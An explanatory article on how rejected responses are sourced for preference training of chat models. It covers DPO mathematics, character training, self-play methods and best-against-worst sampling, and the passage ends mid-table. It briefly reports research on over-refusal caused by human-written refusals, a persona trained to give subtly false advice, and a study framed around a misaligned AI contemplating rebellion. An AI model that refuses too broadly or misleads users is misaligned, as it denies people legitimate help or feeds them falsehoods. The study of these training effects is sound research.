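# Generating rejected responses for preference training of language models

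## What the rejected response does in preference training

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a chat model. A developer marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better and adjusts the model to favour it. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness or tact, because people can often say which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write the ideal one.

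The rejected response may be the model's ordinary output, the lowest-scoring of several samples, or the output of a weaker model. Some developers make it bad on purpose by instructing a model to write a worse answer, editing a good answer, or changing the model's internal state while it writes. These sources give different results because of how training uses the rejected response.

### Preference pairs and their two uses

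A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a common training library, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green".

Most real pairs are less clear-cut. In one pair from *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), a user asks whether a hotel has free Wi-Fi. Both responses answer yes and are acceptable, but the chosen one also offers to book a room. A chosen response may even be worse than what the model being trained already writes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) gives the example of a dataset whose chosen responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones tend to score 6. A model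 whose own responses already score 9 has little to gain from moving towards the chosen ones. This is a realistic concern, since about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, itself a small model from 2024.

Preference training normally starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good responses. The developer keeps two copies of the SFT model. Training changes one copy, called the policy. The other, called the reference model, stays frozen so that the developer can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

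The older use of preference pairs, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to train a reward model that scores the quality of any response. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra output that produces a single number. It learns to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to get higher scores. The rejected response affects the policy only through these scores.

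The other use skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to skip the reward model: a reliable one is hard to train, and a poor one can spoil everything that follows. DPO updates the policy directly on the words of the rejected response, so their source matters more.

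### From a judgement to a loss

Both uses rest on the same assumption about how judgements arise. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying quality score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

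where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A developer trains a reward model by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

DPO gets rid of the separate score by an algebraic substitution. In RLHF the policy maximises its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution:

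$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy, in other words, is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss. Write $\rho_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. Then

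$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it.
- $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy writes $y$ in answer to $x$.
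- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant. A higher value ties the policy more closely to the reference model.

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more likely and negative when training has made it less likely. The loss for each pair is computed from only four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model, so it does not account for how much worse the rejected response is, or in what respect.

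### The push against the rejected response

The gradient shows what a training step does with the two responses. For a single pair, let $m$ be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient of the margin:

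$$\nabla_\theta m=\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the first term in the last bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up, and the second pushes that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is high when the implicit reward is larger for the rejected response than for the chosen one, and it shrinks towards 0 as the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by a wider margin.

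Some numbers help. Take $\beta=0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, and call $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the log-ratio of a response.

| Stage | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Later | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Pair ranked the wrong way | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

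At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and every pair has the same loss and the same weight, however bad its rejected response is. If the policy later gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its original probability ($e^2$) and the rejected response about a twentieth ($e^{-3}$), the margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$. Despite these large changes in probability, the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.38, so training continues to push the two responses' probabilities apart. With $\beta=0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.076.

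The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would also give a loss of 0.474, even though the chosen response would be less likely than before training. This does happen, and it can harm the model.

The weight also limits how much training lowers the probability of the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without the weight, which raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. On summarisation, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. They attributed this to unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower bound, so a model can keep reducing the objective by making the rejected text ever less likely.

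### What reward accuracy measures

During DPO, Hugging Face's training library logs the average implicit reward of the chosen responses and of the rejected responses, and the margin between the two. It also logs the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

A model can have high reward accuracy and still be more likely to write the rejected responses than the chosen ones. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. After the changes in the second row of the table, the policy's values are −58 and −53. The pair counts as correct because the chosen response's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, but the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response.

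Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use the stricter test, which they call ranking accuracy. It checks whether the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one in absolute terms. They proved that the loss on a pair must fall to a certain level before the ranking becomes correct, and that this level is lower when the reference model's initial error is larger. For the pair just described, the level is 0.313, well below the 0.474 reached so far. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, it had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss. Their models are old and small, but the proof does not depend on size. Ranking accuracy also has a flaw. Longer texts have lower probabilities, so a good long answer can rank below a poor short one because of length alone.

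DPO mostly shifts probabilities relative to those of the starting model. The rejected response determines the direction of that shift, so the differences between it and the chosen response matter a great deal.

### One chosen answer, four lessons

For the prompt "Why does ice float?", the chosen response might be "Ice floats because water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the water around it." Four rejected responses could be paired with it.

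| Flaw | Rejected response | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Ice floats because water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the water around it. Any child knows that. | Leave out the insult, or stop sooner |
| False | Ice floats because water traps air as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the water around it. | Give the true cause |
| Shorter | Ice floats because it is less dense than water. | Explain the cause, or write more |
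| Slightly less clear | Ice floats because water, on freezing, undergoes an expansion that leaves it less dense than the water around it. | Use plainer wording |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum with one term for each token. Until two responses first differ, their terms are identical and cancel in the gradient. In the rude pair, everything cancels up to the end of the first sentence. The remaining gradient raises the probability of stopping there and lowers the probability of the insult. In the false pair, the first terms that don't cancel are those for "expands" and "traps". The later words match again, but they follow different text, so their terms cancel only in part.

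Only the false pair directly trains the model to be accurate. A developer who wanted a more truthful model but collected thousands of rude answers as the rejected responses would get a more polite model, and would have no particular reason to expect it to be more truthful.

The table also shows that a pair can teach more than one lesson. The shorter answer omits the cause, but training does not separate that omission from the difference in length. Length here is a surface cue, a feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses but is not the quality the developer means to teach. The hotel pair also has a surface cue, presumably by accident, because its rejected response names the hotel while the chosen one says "it". One such accident has little effect, but if it recurs across a dataset, the model can learn it instead of the intended lesson.

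Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the general rule. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution from which the chosen responses come and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

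Training favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected, and anything equally common in both cancels out. Changing $\pi_l$, the distribution of rejected responses, therefore changes the target even if every chosen response stays the same. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of the two frequencies is raised to the power of 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected would gain a factor of 1,024. Chen and colleagues observed that real training stops far short of this optimum, so the formula is best read as showing the direction in which training shifts probabilities.

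### The choices a developer faces

A developer first has to decide how the two responses should differ. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) distinguishes differences that a model should learn from noisy ones, such as a change in writing style between answers to factual questions. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* recommends pairs that differ along few axes, since these leave less room for unintended differences. By that standard, the false answer about ice is an excellent rejected response for teaching accuracy but useless for teaching politeness.

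A response is on-policy if it is sampled from the model in training, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as a person, another model or an old dataset. Samples from the SFT model are on-policy when training begins and become less so as training changes the model. When the rejected response is on-policy, training lowers the probability of text that the model would actually produce. Huang and Goyal compared on-policy and off-policy data by drawing five responses per prompt from one model and pairing the best with the worst. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat started with a length-corrected win rate of 12.6% on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Training on pairs from its own samples raised this to 22.4%, while training on pairs from Mistral-7B's samples raised it only to 15.5%. LLaMA-3.2-1B, however, did slightly better when trained on samples from Gemma-2-9B than on its own.

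The model can also write the rejected response while its activations are altered, which changes what it writes. Activations are the lists of numbers, one for each token, that each layer of the model receives, changes and passes to the next.

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the rejected response matters less than the quality of the chosen one. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and used worse rejected ones, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better chosen responses, with roughly the same quality gap, added 7.1 to 8.7 points. However, they measured quality with a single reward model and tested the results on a general chat benchmark. The finding is also about overall quality, so it doesn't show which fault a developer should put in the rejected response to teach a particular trait.

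The last step is to check the batch before training on it. For each pair, Huang and Goyal measured the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model, and the difference in their reward-model scores. They divided the rescaled score difference by the sum of the other two to estimate how much of the total difference was wanted. Across their training runs, this ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score difference alone. This moderate correlation is useful for comparing datasets but not precise enough to predict a result. Reward accuracy cannot replace these checks, because it rises just as easily when the model separates the pairs by length or tone.

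The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers sampled several responses from each SFT model, had a judge model score most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For safety data, they required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1 between the two scores. They also discarded pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit what the model could learn from length.

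## Using the model's ordinary output as the rejected response

The simplest source of rejected responses is the model that the developer is about to train. The developer gives it a prompt with no added instruction and labels its output as rejected. The chosen response comes from a source that already shows the desired quality, such as a person, a stronger model, or the same model under an instruction that users will never see. This method requires one rejected sample per prompt and no judge, since the developer decides in advance to prefer the response from the better source.

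### Why this suits a new trait

Suppose a developer wants a model with a light sense of humour. When asked why ice floats, the model gives a correct but dry explanation. The chosen response explains the same thing with a joke about the Titanic. A judge scoring for general quality might well prefer the dry answer, but the developer uses it as the rejected response because it shows the habit that training should change.

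The dry answer is also on-policy when training begins, so making it less likely changes what the model writes, whereas training against insults has little effect on a model that rarely writes them.

Using the model's ordinary output as the rejected response trains the model away from the whole response, including what is good about it. The method also requires the ordinary output to lack the trait being trained. If both responses in a pair are polite, for example, the model doesn't learn politeness from that pair.

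The formula that Pan and colleagues derived shows how far the method can push. The rejected responses now come from the reference model itself, so $\pi_l=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy that minimises the DPO loss becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1/\beta-1}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ the reference model cancels out and the target is $\pi_w$, so the policy would end up writing like the source of the chosen responses. With $\beta=0.1$ the target is proportional to $\pi_w^{10}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{9}$, which exaggerates every difference between the two. Suppose the chosen source jokes in 60% of its answers and the model in 20%, with everything else equal. The target then has a joke in 60% of answers with $\beta=1$ and in practically all of them with $\beta=0.1$. The formula gives only the direction of training, which in this case is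 toward an exaggerated version of the chosen source.

### Giving small models a persona

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used the method to change the persona of small chat models. AI companies call this character training. It shapes the manner and apparent values of an assistant rather than its abilities, and the companies publish few details of how they do it. The procedure builds its preference pairs in five steps:

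1. The developer writes a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe the persona. The humorous one includes a statement about using playful banter.
2. The developer collects prompts. Maiya and colleagues combined LIMA, a small public set of instructions, with new prompts designed to bring out the persona. They wrote several by hand for each statement in the constitution and had Llama 3.3 70B extend the list.
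3. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers each prompt with the constitution in its system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. The system prompt also tells it not to mention its traits. These answers are the chosen responses.
4. The student, which is the model to be trained, answers the same prompts without a constitution. These answers are the rejected responses.
5. The developer strips out the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, so that each pair holds only a user's prompt and two answers, and trains the student with DPO.

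Maiya and colleagues used this method for 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid and concerned with the good of humanity) and misaligned. The student models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each run used about 6 million tokens of data, and both teacher and student sampled at temperature 0.7. The training changed only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model.

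They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and added two terms to the DPO loss. The first is 0.1 times the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response. DPO alone allows that response's probability to fall, and this term penalises the fall. The second term, added for stability, penalises the KL divergence at each token, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. Both terms also counteract the exaggeration that a low $\beta$ makes more likely.

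A second stage, called introspection, follows DPO and uses no rejected responses. The student, now with the constitution in its system prompt, writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a biography or a letter to an earlier version. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts completes the training.

### How much the preference pairs achieved

Maiya and colleagues tested whether models had learned a persona by looking at which traits they chose to express, because models' descriptions of their own character are unreliable. A system prompt named two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user prompt, and a judge model decided which trait it had picked. The researchers used 25,000 of these choices to calculate Elo scores for about 150 traits.

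Before training, the three students ranked the traits quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After training with the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87. The Elo scores of traits opposed to the persona, such as arrogance, also fell, although the constitution describes only wanted behaviour. Elo scores are relative, so some have to fall when others rise, but a reader of the constitution would expect these traits to be the ones that fell.

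The rise to 0.87 reflects the full procedure, which combines DPO and introspection. It may also be partly due to differences in authorship, because the two responses in every pair come from different models as well as different personas. GLM 4.5 Air has its own vocabulary, typical length and formatting, so a student can separate chosen from rejected responses partly by writing more like GLM. Three students with the same teacher would then become more alike regardless of the constitution. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge in this test, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging may introduce circularity.

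GLM's authorship of the chosen responses can't explain every change in the trained models. GLM wrote the chosen responses for both the flourishing and loving constitutions, but the flourishing one made models more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic than the loving one did. A control in which GLM answered with no constitution would show how much of the remaining change comes from its style, but Maiya and colleagues did not include one among the methods they compared.

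Other tests do separate the two training stages. In one, the original model answers a prompt, and the trained model then responds to "Tell me more." A classifier that can tell the 11 personas apart checks whether the follow-up is in character. The F1 score in the table combines how many follow-ups the classifier recognises with how often its predictions are right, and has a maximum of 1. For the last row, a judge model compared the coherence of answers.

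| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up in character after DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up in character after both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Both stages judged more coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

After DPO alone, the students mostly stayed in character but sometimes slipped back into the tone of the preceding ordinary answer. This fits the training data, in which each pair was a single exchange. The pairs trained the students not to write an ordinary answer but gave them no practice at continuing from one. The introspection stage, by contrast, contained ten-turn conversations.

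The full procedure also did better than DPO alone when users told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally. But introspection adds about 8 million tokens of training, so these comparisons don't show whether its content or the extra training caused the improvement.

When asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about falling snow. After DPO on the humorous persona, it wrote about snowflakes like diamonds. It compared its thoughts to popcorn only after the introspection stage. This is one sample from each model, but it shows that a habit of the original model can remain after the stage meant to remove it.

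A model trained on these pairs can also learn faults that come with a persona. The misaligned constitution describes a persona whose advice sounds helpful but misleads, so GLM gave subtly false answers to many of the LIMA questions, and these became chosen responses. The finished Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. With the loving constitution it fell to 65.3%, a drop within the margin of error.

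### Who should write the chosen response

Two methods from 2024 also reject the model's own output but get the chosen responses elsewhere. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which takes the chosen responses from the supervised fine-tuning dataset and treats them as human writing. The model's own answers to the dataset's prompts are the rejected responses. After a round of training, the new model writes the next rejected responses and becomes the reference model.

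Repeating the sampling keeps the rejected responses on-policy as the model changes. It also gives SPIN a natural stopping point. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is 1 for every response, so the target is the current model. The dataset therefore limits how good the model can become, and SPIN rejects the model's answer even when it is better than the human one.

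*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong et al., 2024) proposes SynPO, which uses a refined answer as the chosen response instead of a human one. The model writes new prompts and drafts answers to them, and a model trained as a "response improver" rewrites the drafts. Each rewrite is the chosen response, and the original draft is the rejected one. A rewrite can keep much of the draft's content and wording, so the two responses should have fewer accidental differences than a human answer and a model's. But if the improver mostly makes drafts longer, training on the pairs teaches the model to write longer answers.

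Large differences between the sources of the chosen and rejected responses can do harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Index SLM Technical Report*, where they trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, to refuse unsafe requests. In their first scheme, the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer and the chosen response was a refusal from a human-written collection. In the second, they used a system prompt to make the model refuse, and that refusal became the chosen response.

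The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. Li and colleagues adopted the self-generated refusals, which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. They report no figures for either scheme, so the size of the difference is unknown.

They explain the result by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. The human refusals had high perplexity, so training had to change the model a great deal to make them likely. Their example, a question about how to create a computer virus, suggests a further cause. The human-written refusal only declines to answer for now and invites another question, while the model's own refusal names the request. The former would fit any prompt, so a model that learns it from unsafe requests could easily repeat it on harmless ones.

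This is a reason to have the student write both the chosen and rejected responses whenever a prompt can produce the wanted behaviour. Maiya and colleagues instead had an outside teacher write the chosen responses. This may give a richer persona than a model of 4 to 8 billion parameters can produce when prompted, but the chosen responses also carry the teacher's style.

### When the ordinary answer is the chosen one

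The model's ordinary answer is worse only in comparison with the response it is paired with. *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (2024) describes several ways to make pairs from one model by adding a style instruction to the prompt, and the ordinary answer is the rejected response in some and the chosen response in others.

| Variant | Chosen response | Rejected response | Prompt used in training |
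|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging (ENC) | Answer to a prompt that asks for a good style | Ordinary answer | Plain prompt |
| Discouraging (DIS) | Ordinary answer | Answer to a prompt that asks for a bad style | Plain prompt |
| Instruction negation | Ordinary answer | Answer to a prompt that asks for a bad style | Prompt that asks for the bad style |

In the encouraging variant, the model being trained generates the chosen response itself, and its ordinary output is the rejected response. A fourth variant generates the two responses with opposing instructions and doesn't use the ordinary output. Toxicity researchers have also used ordinary output as the chosen response.

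The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, with 1,000 samples for each test. On a benchmark of social bias, the discouraging variant improved on the original model, while the encouraging variant did worse. According to the paper, the model could easily write a biased answer on request but couldn't reliably follow an instruction to be unbiased. The supposedly improved answers were therefore hardly less biased than the ordinary ones, so the model could learn little about bias from the pairs.

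The model's ordinary answer should be the rejected response only if the developer can reliably produce a better one. If it is easier to produce a worse one, the ordinary answer can serve as the chosen response instead. No pair then contains an answer better than what the model already writes, so the pairs can move the model away from a fault but can't demonstrate a new trait.

Instruction negation differs from the discouraging variant only in the prompt, which requests the bad style. The model learns to answer as if the request weren't there. In one test, a model already trained to leave names out of its summaries mentioned 0.2 names and places on average. An instruction to include all names raised this to 1.78. After training with that instruction in the prompt and the plain answer as the chosen response, the average was 0.32. The same pair of answers can therefore change a default or keep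 users from overriding it, depending on the prompt.

### Distilling a constitution without rejected responses

A newer method keeps the constitution and the model's ordinary output but drops the pairs. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used it to make models prefer modest, reliable gains to long shots. The motive is safety, since a misaligned AI that disliked risk might accept a small payment for cooperating with people rather than gamble on a rebellion.

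The student answers a prompt without a constitution, as before. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution $c$ in its system prompt. It writes nothing. It only computes how likely it would have been to produce each token $y_t$ of the student's answer, given the tokens before it. The training signal is the log-ratio

$$\hat r_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t}),$$

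where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. If the student was more likely than the teacher to write the token, $\hat r_t$ is positive and training makes the token less likely. If it was less likely, training makes the token more likely.

Training still uses the model's ordinary answer, but corrects each token separately instead of giving the whole answer one label. Teacher and student share weights, so the gap between them comes only from the constitution and from what the student has learned so far. Once the student matches the teacher, the signal is zero on average, whereas the DPO target with a low $\beta$ lies well beyond the source of the chosen responses.

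Dhoot and colleagues trained four models on 960 open-ended decision problems, such as whether to take a better-paid but less secure job. They wrote 12 versions of the constitution and trained one student on each. All 12 describe an agent that values a gain of $x$ dollars at $u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$, so it finds a 50% chance of $100 about as good as a certain $38. Each test question offers a choice of gambles, and the score is the share of questions on which the model picks the option with the highest expected value of $u$.

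Unlike the distilled students, the three baselines were trained on demonstrations in the test's multiple-choice format. The first used SFT on 1,000 worked risk-averse answers. The second, tie-training, replaced 300 of those with answers to questions whose best options were exactly tied. The third used DPO on 600 pairs, each with a worked risk-averse answer as the chosen response and a worked risk-neutral answer as the rejected one. The table averages the scores over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

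| Model | Untrained | Distilled, best of 12 | Distilled, mean of 12 | SFT | Tie-training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The best distilled student beat every baseline on both Gemma models but lost to the best baseline on both Qwen models. This comparison favors distillation because it uses the best of 12 students, while each baseline was a single run. When the 12 students' scores are averaged, distillation still leads on Gemma-4-12B but falls well behind tie-training on Gemma-4-31B. The SFT score on Qwen3.5-9B is uncertain because more than 5% of that model's answers were unreadable.

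The best Qwen students overtook the baselines when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task or asking the model to divide a budget. These students scored 0.90 and 0.95 on average, against 0.46 to 0.57 for the baselines. On Gemma, the baselines did as well as the students or better. When a question listed no options, the baselines often reused the answer template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble.

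Distillation also had side effects. The best Gemma-4-31B student became too cautious, and its score on questions where the right choice is to accept a favourable gamble fell from 0.82 to 0.62. All four models became more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. A control constitution about looking after a small-town mineral collection raised Gemma-4-12B's risk score from 0.10 to 0.22, so a little of the gain is unrelated to risk.

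The DPO baseline that gave weak results on Gemma took its rejected responses from a released dataset, not from the models in training, so those results are not evidence against rejecting ordinary output. None of the baselines paired a constitution-guided answer with the student's own ordinary one, which leaves open whether on-policy distillation is better than the recipe that Maiya and colleagues used. Distillation requires fresh samples from the student and a teacher's probability for every token at each training step, whereas a developer can generate preference pairs once, inspect them and reuse them.

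## Sampling several responses and choosing which one to reject

The model in training can also supply both responses in a pair. Sampling is random, so ten answers to the same prompt will differ, and some will be better than others. A developer who can score them uses a good one as the chosen response and a worse one as the rejected response. Both are on-policy when training begins, and neither has another model's style.

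This method can only select from what the model already writes, so ranking the samples can't teach humour if none of them contains a joke. Pan and colleagues proved that a DPO step leaves the probability of a high-quality response unchanged if that response never appears in the pairs. Real networks share parameters between responses, so the probability may still change, but no term in the loss pushes it up.

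One remedy is to sample under more varied conditions. *Ada-RS* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model when to reason at length before it answers. The method samples equal numbers of candidates with reasoning switched on and off, so every batch contains both behaviours. It then accepts each possible pair with a probability that depends on the pair's rewards.

### From a batch to a pair

The usual procedure has four steps:

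1. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model or a judge model scores each response.
3. The developer takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one.
4. The developer picks the rejected response from the rest, usually the one with the lowest score. This is best-against-worst selection.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used this recipe at Nvidia on a model built from Llama 3 70B. The researchers sampled 10 responses to each of 20,000 prompts at temperature 0.7. Their reward model rated five attributes from 0 to 4, three of which they combined into one score: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They left out verbosity and complexity, so the score gave no direct credit for length. They ran DPO for three epochs on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt.

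The model had already had one round of DPO on human-rated pairs, and the new round changed its scores little. Its win rate on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, went from 41.8% to 42.5%, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval went from 30.7% to 29.2%. Both changes are about the size of the measurement error or smaller.

### Batch size, temperature and scorer error

Sampling more responses widens the average gap between the best and worst scores. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest score is on average 1.16$\sigma$ below the mean in a batch of 5, 1.54$\sigma$ below in a batch of 10, and 2.75$\sigma$ below in a batch of 200. The highest score is on average the same distance above the mean, so going from 5 samples to 200 widens the gap from 2.3$\sigma$ to 5.5$\sigma$.

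Temperature affects $\sigma$ because it controls how strongly the model favours its most likely next token. At a temperature near 0, the samples are almost identical and their ranking means little. A high temperature gives more variety but also more incoherent answers, which best-against-worst selection tends to reject. Wang and colleagues also set top-p to 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability and so removes the strangest continuations.

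Scorer error matters most for the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a batch. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and the two vary equally, then on average half of the distance between the lowest score and the batch average is error. Rare, large errors are worse, especially in large batches. If the scorer badly underrates 1% of responses, a batch of 5 contains such a response 5% of the time, but a batch of 200 contains one 87% of the time. The lowest-scoring response in a large batch may therefore be a good answer with a wrong score. Consistent bias causes a different problem. For example, a scorer that scores long answers too highly produces pairs that differ in length.

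### What happens as the batch grows

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether more samples give better pairs. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B: one fine-tuned on a public chat dataset (the "base" models below) and the developers' own instruction-tuned version. The models answered UltraFeedback prompts at temperature 0.8, and a public reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers.

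When the best sampled response was preferred and the worst rejected, the instruction-tuned Llama did slightly worse with 400 samples per prompt than with 5. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring responses caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and selected those with scores closest to seven values: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. These seven responses can form 21 pairs of a better and a worse response. The researchers trained each of the four models on each type of pair, for 84 runs in all. The table shows the win rates when the chosen response is the one with the maximum score.

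| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
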